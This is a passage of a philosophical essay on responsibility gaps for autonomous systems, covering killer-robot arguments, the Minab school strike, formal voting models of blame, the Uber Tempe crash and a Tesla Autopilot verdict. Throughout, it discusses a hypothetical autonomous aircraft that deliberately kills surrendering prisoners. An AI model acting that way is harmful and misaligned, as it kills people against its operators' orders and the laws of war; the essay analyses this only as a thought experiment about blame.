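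They therefore accept a gap in blame and think it is tolerable. The philosopher Zac Cogley objects, in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, that the same reasoning would excuse people. Suppose an army trains a battalion better than any before it, and one of its soldiers commits a war crime. We would still want to know whether the soldier deserved punishment, however low the battalion's overall risk. This is a good reason not to treat Sparrow's aircraft like a bridge, since the aircraft killed the prisoners on purpose. But Simpson and Müller apply their standard only to machines whose goals the programmers have fixed. They give a different answer, drawn from their discussion of child soldiers, for machines that partly choose their own goals.

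### The commanding officer

Armies already hold an artillery officer responsible if a stray shell hits the wrong people, because she knew some shells would land off target and accepted that risk by ordering fire. Sparrow thinks this rule might work for a robot that was merely unpredictable. But armies want autonomous weapons because, unlike shells, they are supposed to choose targets well. He argues that if the aircraft really chose to kill the prisoners, the officer's order did not determine the killing, and it would be unfair to punish her for it.

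In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) replies that the officer controlled more than this suggests. On his definition, someone controls an outcome if she can give an order, and the outcome would occur in every relevantly similar situation where she gave it and in none where she didn't. The officer has no such control over the bombing of these particular soldiers, because in similar situations the aircraft might have bombed someone else or nobody. But she does control whether an aircraft that may bomb somebody is in the air. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and thinks that controlling it gives her all the control she needs to be responsible for taking the risk.

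In one of his examples, a killer uses a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies but is obviously responsible. In another, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous. The climber and a ranger die. The head must answer for this decision and perhaps apologise for it, but is to blame only if it was negligent or reckless.

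The rescue is the better comparison, because the killer was certain to cause a death and wanted to. It also suggests that the argument proves less than it seems to. The probabilistic outcome includes the case in which no bombs fall, so controlling that outcome only means controlling whether the aircraft takes off. The shopkeeper had that much control over the agent that sent false invoices. The officer is therefore accountable for sending the aircraft, but her culpability depends on how reasonable the risk was and what she knew about it. Himmelreich would probably agree, since he calls control at most a partial ground of responsibility.

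He is more confident about what she should have known. He says everybody knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong targets, and that this applies to a machine that intends to kill the wrong people as well as to one that misidentifies them. But "it may kill the wrong people" is nearly as broad as "the agent may do something bad". If tests had shown that the aircraft sometimes attacked surrendering soldiers, the officer could have kept it away from places where surrender was likely, and she would be to blame if she hadn't. But if no machine had ever killed out of anything like revenge, it is hard to say what precaution she neglected, other than not using the weapon.

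### Accepting the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's view that neither the programmer nor the machine can be blamed, and that simply assigning the blame to an officer would be unfair. They suggest that before an army uses autonomous weapons, a president or general should volunteer to publicly accept blame for whatever the weapons do, and punishment if necessary. They call this "blank check" responsibility. Accepting it would be a condition of holding the office, in exchange for the prestige, and if nobody was willing to accept it, the weapons should not be used.

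They compare the general to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for what her officers do even when nobody can trace it to anything she did. They admit that this works like scapegoating, in which people blame someone who has no connection to the act, but the general, unlike a scapegoat, agrees to take the blame.

The general's consent clearly makes her liable, but it is much less clear that it makes her culpable. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, but we don't think the guarantor broke a promise to the bank. Imagine two generals who send out the same weapon after the same careful tests, with the same terrible result. The first agreed beforehand to be punished for whatever the weapon did, and the second refused. It would be odd to say that the first behaved worse, and most of us would probably think better of her. If the tests had been careless, both would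 be culpable, regardless of who had agreed to be punished.

Champagne and Tonkens anticipate part of this. They consider the objection that their proposal is a good policy compromise but doesn't really connect the general morally to the killing. They reply that this assumes blame requires a causal link or something similar, which we don't have to accept. But the general is causally linked to the killing, since she approved the weapon. The problem is that she may not be at fault, and agreeing to accept blame doesn't change whether she is.

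This matters more for punishment than for compensation. Imprisoning a careful general because she once signed a form is harder to justify than making her pay damages, even if she signed it sincerely.

The proposal still has advantages. A general who might go to prison has a strong reason to insist on good tests, and the dead soldiers' families would know whom to ask for an explanation. The general could explain why she sent the aircraft, though perhaps not why it killed the prisoners.

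### The machine

Sparrow argues against trying the machine because he doubts it could be punished. We could stop a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but he thinks this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us as a person's suffering does. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if we later learned that another aircraft had dropped the bombs. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this test. If one did, it would matter morally as much as a human soldier, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would sacrifice a life of equal worth.

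Cogley thinks we could have good reasons to punish a robot that can't suffer. A useful military robot would need some way to learn from its mistakes, including its moral ones. Cogley imagines an internal state called machine guilt, which would register that an action was wrong, and how seriously, and would change how the robot judges such actions in future. People blame one another partly to mark an act as wrong and partly to get the wrongdoer to admit it. A robot with machine guilt could respond to both, so Cogley argues it would deserve blame within the area it was trained for. Since the robot would feel no pain, its treatment might not strictly count as punishment, but could express condemnation and improve its conduct. Cogley suspects that any further reason for wanting wrongdoers to suffer is a bad one.

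This is plausible about correction but less convincing about desert, because changing a robot's behaviour after a massacre is hard to distinguish from repairing it. A mechanic who adjusts a faulty elevator also improves its behaviour, but nobody thinks the elevator deserved the adjustment. Cogley would reply that the elevator doesn't recognise anything as wrong. But Sparrow and Cogley disagree mainly about whether machine guilt involves recognising a wrong or only storing a number that leads to different behaviour, and the essay settles this by describing what the guilt state does.

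Cogley also thinks it would be wrong to send a robot without these abilities into a place where it has to make moral distinctions. If that is right, the people who sent Sparrow's aircraft may be to blame after all, because the aircraft recognised the surrender but gave it no weight.

### Child soldiers

Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that the aircraft can be too independent for its commander to be responsible and still not independent enough to be responsible itself. A child with a rifle makes real decisions that the adults who gave the orders don't fully control. But the child doesn't understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks robot weapons will probably be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

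Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, denies that there is any such position, because the weapon either is a moral agent or isn't. If it isn't, its apparent decisions result from human decisions, and people are responsible to the extent that they should have known about the harm and could have acted otherwise. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident like any other failure of military equipment. If the weapon is a moral agent, it is responsible for what it does, and we may be wronging it by making it fight for us. Robillard thinks it is much more likely that the weapon isn't a moral agent.

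Robillard is probably right about any weapon that armies use today. But the choice between instrument and fully responsible person doesn't hold in general, since a ten-year-old is neither. Robillard even says that an autonomous weapon would be responsible in proportion to its autonomy, which seems to allow for a partly responsible machine.

Simpson and Müller accept that children can leave a responsibility gap. They cite the murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys in England in 1993. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, as Simpson and Müller suppose, nobody was fully responsible. But they think Sparrow is wrong about child soldiers. In their view, Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Kony wanted unjust killings, but Simpson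 and Müller don't think their point depends on this. Someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and lets them drive off alone is negligent, and responsible for any crash. Likewise, whoever gives a weapon to a child or a robot that isn't competent to use it is responsible for what happens.

This seems to me the best reply to Sparrow's comparison, but it depends on the robot being incompetent. When a learner passes the driving test, the instructor stops being responsible because the new driver starts to be. A robot might pass every competence test we could reasonably set, which would make it reasonable to use, and still be unable to take over any responsibility. If it then killed prisoners, nobody would have been negligent, and we couldn't blame the robot either. A responsibility gap is most likely to remain in this case, though such cases would be rare if the tests were good.

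### Whether a just war needs someone to blame

Even if there are such cases, it doesn't follow that using the weapons is wrong. Sparrow also needs his premise about just wars. He thinks respect for our enemies requires, at a minimum, that somebody accept responsibility for killing them, and that otherwise we treat them like vermin. Families of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why their relatives died. There is also a practical reason, since nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the criminals. Sparrow accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame for an accident in war. He objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible, which he thinks is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

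If an army used the aircraft anyway, it would have to either hold nobody responsible for the killings or punish an officer for something she didn't control, and Sparrow considers both unjust.

Simpson and Müller think the premise focuses on the wrong question. In their view, civilians can fairly demand a lower risk of unjust death. They require that robots put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows.

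The first condition is stricter than a demand for fewer deaths overall. Simpson and Müller borrow an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Only about 11 people would die, but a million people would face five times the danger for the sake of the rest. Simpson and Müller reject policies like this. A second policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for everyone else, so about 10 people would die. The benefits are unequal, but everyone is safer. Robots that met the first condition would be like the second policy, with the army's own soldiers as the group that faces no risk.

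Suppose a human army would murder ten prisoners in a war and a robot army would murder one. We could put ten murderers on trial in the first case, and perhaps nobody in the second. Sparrow's premise seems to favour the human army, but the prisoners would be unlikely to agree. The example also assumes we know how many prisoners each army would kill. An army that can't be embarrassed by a trial has less reason to find out how many prisoners its robots kill, or to tell anyone.

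There is little evidence yet that the first condition holds. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI in choosing targets in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced the AI. That doesn't show that the AI caused the increase, and people were still choosing the targets with its help. But those who rely on the risk argument need evidence that harm falls. Robots seem more likely to meet the condition in the places Simpson and Müller mention first, such as underwater, in space and in air combat, where there are few civilians.

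### The school in Minab

The most discussed military failure involving AI so far was quite unlike Sparrow's example. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the dead were children. Bloomberg reported that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the site as a target.

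Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the causes were flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan's summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). The headline is stronger than these findings, in which AI is one of several causes. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) adds ignored warnings to the list. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so all of this may need correcting.

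If the reports are right, Maven processed old information and people trusted the result; it didn't decide to kill children for reasons of its own. The obvious precaution was to look at a recent picture of the building, and nobody needed to understand the software to think of that. Possible culprits include people who let the information go out of date, cut the staff who protected civilians, ignored the warnings or approved the strike. It may be hard to divide the blame between them, as it was with the Therac-25 radiation machine, but that is different from having nobody to blame.

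David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does not settle who was responsible. Sparrow had already described a fighter pilot who fires at an icon on a screen because an AI has labelled it an enemy, and asked whether we could still hold the pilot responsible if the label was wrong. Someone who approves a target in a hurry has control over the strike but may know almost nothing about the building. In that case more of the blame belongs to whoever designed a procedure that let people approve targets they knew so little about.

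Two recent works on military AI support this reading. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) points out that armies mostly combine people and machines rather than replacing one with the other, and disputes that gaps in accountability for targeting mistakes are inevitable. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further, attributing any such gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. This fits Minab well, but it is too strong as a claim about all possible weapons, because it doesn't allow for a machine that does something terrible even though a careful institution tested it properly.

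### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Sparrow wanted armies not to use such weapons, and Simpson and Müller wanted governments to regulate them rather than ban them. Governments have so far agreed to neither. At a UN conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, 128 states agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons (*UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Nearly a hundred countries had wanted to negotiate something legally binding. The United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

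The conference works by consensus, so a few states could hold out for weaker terms. The mandate asks countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to a Guardian report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Press accounts of the deal focus on whether the rules will be binding and don't mention any agreement about who would be responsible for an unlawful killing.

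The members of the same convention had already endorsed guiding principles in 2019, including one that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. This principle rules out Cogley's candidate, the machine, but leaves open whether the designer or the officer is responsible. A future agreement could require each state to name an officer who answers for every autonomous weapon it uses, much as Champagne and Tonkens propose. Families would then know whom to ask for answers, though the officer might have done nothing wrong.

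## A committee vote for which no single member is responsible

A responsibility gap can arise among people, without any machine involved. Suppose that three directors decide by majority vote whether to release a product that will injure some customers. If two vote yes and one votes no, either yes voter could have stopped the release by voting no. But if all three vote yes, each can truthfully say that the product would have been released however she had voted. It would be strange if a third yes vote left fewer people responsible for the release.

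This reasoning uses the but-for test, which is whether the harm would have happened without one person's act if everyone else had acted as they did. Several recent papers in logic and computer science use a stricter test, partly so that designers of a decision procedure can look for responsibility gaps in it beforehand.

### Who could have guaranteed a different result

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, consider decisions in which each person acts once, in a fixed order, and knows what the earlier people did. Person *i* is responsible for a harm if this formula is true:

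$$\neg\gamma \;\wedge\; \exists v_i\, \forall v_{i+1} \dots \forall v_n\; \gamma$$

Here *n* is the number of people, $v_i$ is person *i*'s choice, and γ (gamma) is the condition their choices ought to meet, in this case that fewer than two directors vote yes. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every". So a person is responsible if the harm happened and, given the earlier choices, she had an option that would have prevented it whatever the later people did. This is a strict version of the control condition.

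The directors can release the product in four ways, and the two tests often disagree about them:

| Votes, in order | Responsible on the but-for test | Responsible on the formal definition |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | nobody | nobody |
| yes, yes, no | first and second | nobody |
| yes, no, yes | first and third | third |
| no, yes, yes | second and third | second and third |

The but-for test and the formal definition give different results because the test holds everyone else's vote fixed, while the definition holds only the earlier votes fixed. When the votes are yes, yes, no, the first director could not have guaranteed the product's rejection by voting no, since the other two might still have voted yes. A no from the second would have left the decision to the third. When the third voted, the product already had a majority.

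The definition fits what the directors knew when they voted, since nobody can be sure how a colleague will vote later. But under this definition, a director who voted for the release can be excused because the others might have released it anyway. That is a weak defence, especially if one of the others then voted against the release.

In this literature, a procedure has a gap if a harm can happen for which nobody is responsible. Unlike Da Silva's definition of a responsibility gap, this definition does not require an intuition that somebody ought to be responsible. A procedure allows diffusion if more than one person can be responsible for the same harm, which may tempt each of them to blame the others. The directors' vote has both faults, with a gap in two of the four cases and diffusion in one.

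A secret paper ballot makes the gap larger. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) point out that no member of a three-person committee is ever individually responsible for the result of such a ballot, even when the vote is two to one, because no single vote can guarantee it. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), they also mention the paper ballot as a way to avoid diffusion without giving one person all the power. The ballot does avoid diffusion, but only because, on their definition, it never makes anyone responsible.

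### Control without fault, and fault without control

Jiang and Naumov's paper on gaps and diffusion defines responsibility in a way that is far from ordinary blame. In one example, Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind smashed into his car and broke his neck. In their model, the lorry driver could not have prevented the collision by braking, but the uncle could have prevented it by driving on, so the uncle is responsible and the lorry driver is not. Most of us would first ask whether the lorry driver had been negligent by following too closely. The model begins when the light changes, so it leaves out anything the driver did wrong before then.

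The definition can also excuse people who are plainly at fault. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, imagine three people who vote by paper ballot on whether to spare a cat, and all vote to kill it. Nobody is responsible under the formal definition, though Mohsen and Naumov accept that most people would hold all three responsible. Under a different test, based on best effort, all three are responsible, because each could have voted to spare the cat, which could only have helped, and did not.

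This seems right for the three directors too, at least if they knew about the injuries. The unanimous vote therefore means that no director alone controlled the outcome, but it doesn't convincingly show that none of them is culpable. It is also natural to blame the directors jointly, since any two of them could have prevented the release. If they agreed over lunch to vote yes, each took part in a common plan, which we would miss by judging each director separately.

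In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) worry that members of a group will pass shared blame to one another, and study an alternative. Someone has second-order responsibility if she could have guaranteed that the responsibility gap would not arise. Their example is a conference chair who never assigns a reviewer to a paper, so no reviewer is at fault when the review doesn't arrive. Third-order responsibility is responsibility for a gap at the second order, and so on. They prove that when *n* people act in turn and could have avoided the harm, somebody is responsible at the *n*th order or lower.

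In the directors' case, second-order responsibility is enough. Both gaps begin with two yes votes, so either the first or the second director could have prevented the gap by voting no. But this makes two people responsible, and they can still blame each other. The reason for blaming them is also odd, because they did wrong by voting for a harmful product, and it hardly matters that they also left the company without anyone to blame for it.

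### The discursive dilemma

It is harder to find anyone at fault if the directors vote on the reasons for a release instead of the release itself. Suppose that the company releases a product if a majority thinks it works, a majority thinks the risk is small and a majority thinks the label is clear. Each director has a different doubt:

| | Does it work? | Is the risk small? | Is the label clear? | Should we release it? |
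|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | no | yes | yes | no |
| Second director | yes | no | yes | no |
| Third director | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | yes, by the rule |

A company can release a product that every director thinks it should withhold. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this the discursive dilemma and treats it as a general form of a paradox already known in jurisprudence. He argues elsewhere that no member is responsible for such a result, since they all opposed it.

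The philosophers Braham and van Hees disagree in *Voids or Fragmentation*. On their test, someone is responsible for an outcome if she helped to cause it and had another option that was less likely to contribute to it. The first director could have said that the risk was large, although she believed it was small. Together with the second director's vote, this would have made a majority against the product on that question and stopped the release. If such tactical voting is reasonable, there is no responsibility gap, but a duty to answer every question honestly would create one.

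The excuse seems weak, at least for a company board. A director who sees that people will get hurt should probably misstate her view of the risk or, better, point out that the procedure is about to produce a result nobody wants. A judge has a stronger duty to answer each question as she sees it.

Under Braham and van Hees's test, all three directors are also responsible for the earlier unanimous vote. Two yes votes are enough for a release, so each director's vote was a necessary part of a sufficient pair and therefore a cause. A no vote could not have contributed to the release. The test still leaves a gap when two friends forget to arrange where to meet and go to different places, because neither place was the better guess. But they were careless to forget, and the model leaves that out too.

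### Why a procedure without gaps or fragments needs a dictator

People can also be responsible for different features of the same outcome, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation. In their example, a hiring committee splits evenly between Alice and Ben, who are social choice theorists, and Charlie, who is an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Alice's supporter is responsible for a social choice theorist getting the job, but not for a man getting it. For Charlie's supporter it is the other way round, and only the chair is responsible for every feature.

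Braham and van Hees prove that if there are at least three possible outcomes, a procedure that never allows responsibility gaps or fragmentation must be a dictatorship, meaning that one person can bring about any of the outcomes, whatever the others do.

The proof can start with a member who does all she can for Alice, but Ben gets the job. She is not responsible for Alice's defeat. Without fragmentation, she cannot be responsible for any other feature of the result, so Ben's supporters bear all the responsibility. Braham and van Hees show that this is possible only if Ben's supporters had the power to get him hired whatever everyone else did.

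If the smallest group that can force Ben's appointment had several members, one of them could switch to Alice while the rest still backed Ben and everyone outside the group backed Charlie. Charlie could not win, because the outsiders could then force his appointment while the group could force Ben's. Ben could not win, because the remaining members could then force his appointment without the one who switched, and the original group would not be the smallest. So Alice would win, and the member who switched could force her appointment alone. By a similar step, that member could also force Ben's appointment alone, so the smallest group must have only one member. The same is true for every candidate, and it must be the same person each time, since two people cannot each have the power to force a different result.

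The theorem does not apply to a plain yes-or-no vote, because the result has only one feature to be responsible for, but it does apply once the directors can also release the product with a warning. Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than gaps or a dictator. This is sensible, since people who play different parts in a harm are often at fault for different things, as in many road accidents.

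### What the tool view would need

None of these papers discusses the view of AI as a tool, but the theorem suggests an inference about it. If exactly one person were responsible for every feature of every outcome, there would be no gaps and no fragmentation. So this is guaranteed only where one person decides everything. Someone using a hammer is roughly in this position. The shopkeeper whose agent sent false invoices was not, because the developer and perhaps a deployer had already shaped what the agent would do.

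The inference is weaker if we care only about harms. Jiang and Naumov stress that when people act in turn, many procedures make exactly one person responsible for each harm. Suppose the directors vote by secret ballot and a safety officer can then veto the release. Under the formal definition, she alone is responsible for every harmful release, although she cannot order one herself. The tool view might therefore not need a dictator if the user could always stop the harm and nobody else could.

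A defender of the tool view might also cite an example in Naumov and Tao's paper on gaps. A dean can decide a question herself or hand it to a committee of three. She is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because she could have guaranteed the opposite by deciding herself. Similarly, the shopkeeper could have prevented the false invoices by collecting the bills herself. But the developer could have prevented them too, by not releasing the agent, so the result is diffusion rather than a single responsible user. Under the definition, it also doesn't matter whether either of them had any reason to expect false invoices.

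### A machine on the committee

Now suppose a machine that cannot be responsible for anything casts one of the directors' three votes. On the formal definition, the effect depends on when it votes. If it votes first, nothing changes, because the first voter was never responsible. If it votes second, there are no new gaps, but the third director is now the only person responsible when the votes are no, yes, yes. If it votes last, nobody is responsible when the votes are yes, no, yes, so the number of cases with a gap rises from two of the four to three.

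Under the but-for test, the machine adds no responsibility gaps wherever it votes, because at least one of the two yes votes in a two-to-one release comes from a person who could have stopped the release. The machine's vote also does not excuse the people who voted yes under Braham and van Hees's test, because the machine cannot release the product alone.

If two machines outvote the committee's one remaining director, nobody on the committee is responsible for the decision by any of these tests. Whoever gave the machines a majority may be at fault, depending on what that person should have known about how the machines would vote.

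Mohsen and Naumov suggest arranging groups of AI agents so that at least two are responsible for every harm, in the sense that each could have prevented it. In one example, three agents decide which lakes six factories dump their waste in, and whenever the fish in a lake die, two of the agents could each have prevented the deaths. This arrangement protects well against a single faulty agent. But if machines cannot deserve blame, adding a second responsible agent makes the harm less likely without giving us anyone to blame when it happens.

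*The Accountability Horizon* proves a broader result about groups of people and AI agents. It sets conditions for assigning responsibility to individuals, including that nobody's share exceeds what they could foresee and that the shares always add up to full responsibility. In its model, no scheme can meet all the conditions once the AI agents are autonomous enough and there is a feedback loop between them and people. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because anyone who thinks some harms are partly bad luck will not expect the shares to add up to full responsibility.

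## The self-driving car that kills a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if the software failed. Unlike the directors who voted unanimously for a harmful product, several people in this case could probably each have prevented the death alone.

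The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures but does not assign blame.

### What the software did

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away and the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software then had to classify her and predict her path, and its results kept changing:

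| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle or unknown object, alternating | along the next lane or not moving, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | not moving, partly in the car's lane |
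| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its past positions. It generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions, so each new label left it with no record of Herzberg's movement across the road. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

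The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, so that it could check for a false alarm or the driver could take over, but nothing alerted the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if the braking Uber allowed could prevent the crash entirely. That braking could not, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

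Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the emergency began. A steady deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared would have stopped it in that distance. The police found that the car could brake at about 9 on that road, but Uber had capped automatic braking at 7. If the car had started braking immediately and reached that cap at once, it would have slowed to under 20 mph by impact. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have been going at over 30 mph.

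The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

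The test car recorded no sensor or system failures that night, much like Matthias's elevator, which strands a passenger although nothing in it has broken. But his excuse for the elevator's manufacturer doesn't apply well to Uber. Whatever the car's software had learned about recognising objects, it discarded past positions and delayed braking because Uber had designed it to, not because of anything it learned on the road.

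### What the driver and the company did

Vasquez was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

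Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. It then gave the driver a simpler tablet and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. The driver no longer had a second observer and now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

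Uber also had cameras pointing at its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers on camera breaking the phone ban and dismissed nine of them. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez, who had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber's self-driving unit had over 1,000 staff but no safety division or formal safety plan.

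Uber had good reason to expect both a jaywalking pedestrian and a distracted driver. It trained its drivers with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met real ones. It had also caught drivers using their phones. This knowledge was easily specific enough to suggest precautions, even though nobody could have predicted that Herzberg would cross that road at 9.58 on a Sunday evening.

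Uber should also have known that a person who monitors a good automated system tends to stop paying attention, which psychologists call automation complacency. People get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. This makes letting her mind wander easier to excuse than watching a television show, although the NTSB treats her distraction as a typical effect of complacency.

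### Who was charged and who paid

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by a company that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

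By then, Arizona prosecutors had decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and as far as the reports cited here show, she was the only one prosecuted. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Billeaud and Snow reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. The original charge carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News, and the plea agreement allowed her conviction to become a misdemeanour. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family (FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*).

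### The Benavides verdict

A civil jury divided the fault for a different crash between the driver and Tesla. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that still requires the driver to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and was looking for it when the car ran a stop sign at over 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

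McGee settled separately with the victims' side, and their case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami. Tesla argued McGee was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). The plaintiffs' lawyer agreed that McGee had been negligent but said Tesla was also at fault, because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system wasn't designed for and didn't switch it off when they showed signs of distraction (Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*).

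Tesla had some warning of the second problem. After a fatal 2016 crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot in Williston, Florida, the NTSB named the driver's overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause. It then asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of detecting inattentive drivers.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla owed 33% of the compensatory damages, about $43 million, and all of the punitive damages, for a total of $243 million. McGee was not a defendant, so he owed nothing under the verdict.

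Tesla said a pretrial agreement capped punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensation, which would cut the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs said the cap was a multiple of the whole compensation (Michigan Public, 2025). In 2026 Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's attempt to overturn the verdict, and the $243 million award stood (Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

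The result depended a good deal on who was hurt. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), and under the rules of most states a driver whom a jury found 67% at fault would collect nothing. Tesla could have made exactly the same mistakes and paid nothing for them. (Product liability law, which governs when a manufacturer must pay, is a subject of its own.)

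### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person closest to the controls absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

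The Tempe case fits this description because prosecutors charged Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, but nobody who designed the software or removed the second person from the car. But Vasquez had more control than the term suggests. She could have stopped the car if she had been watching, and she chose to stream a show when her job was mainly to keep watch.

The safety driver told investigators that just before the crash she was attending to the tablet, which her job sometimes required, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it. Had her account been true, the case would have been a much better example of a responsibility gap. If she had looked away from the road to record an unusual event, she would have been following Uber's procedure, and a charge of negligent homicide would have been hard to justify.

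Tesla's defence also tried to put the whole blame on the driver, McGee. After the verdict, the company complained that the plaintiffs were blaming the car when the driver had "admitted and accepted responsibility", according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. McGee's admission is good evidence that he was at fault, but it doesn't rule out fault on Tesla's part. The jury agreed that he was at fault and still made the company pay. Two court cases can't show whether people generally blame drivers too much, which would have to be tested in experiments.

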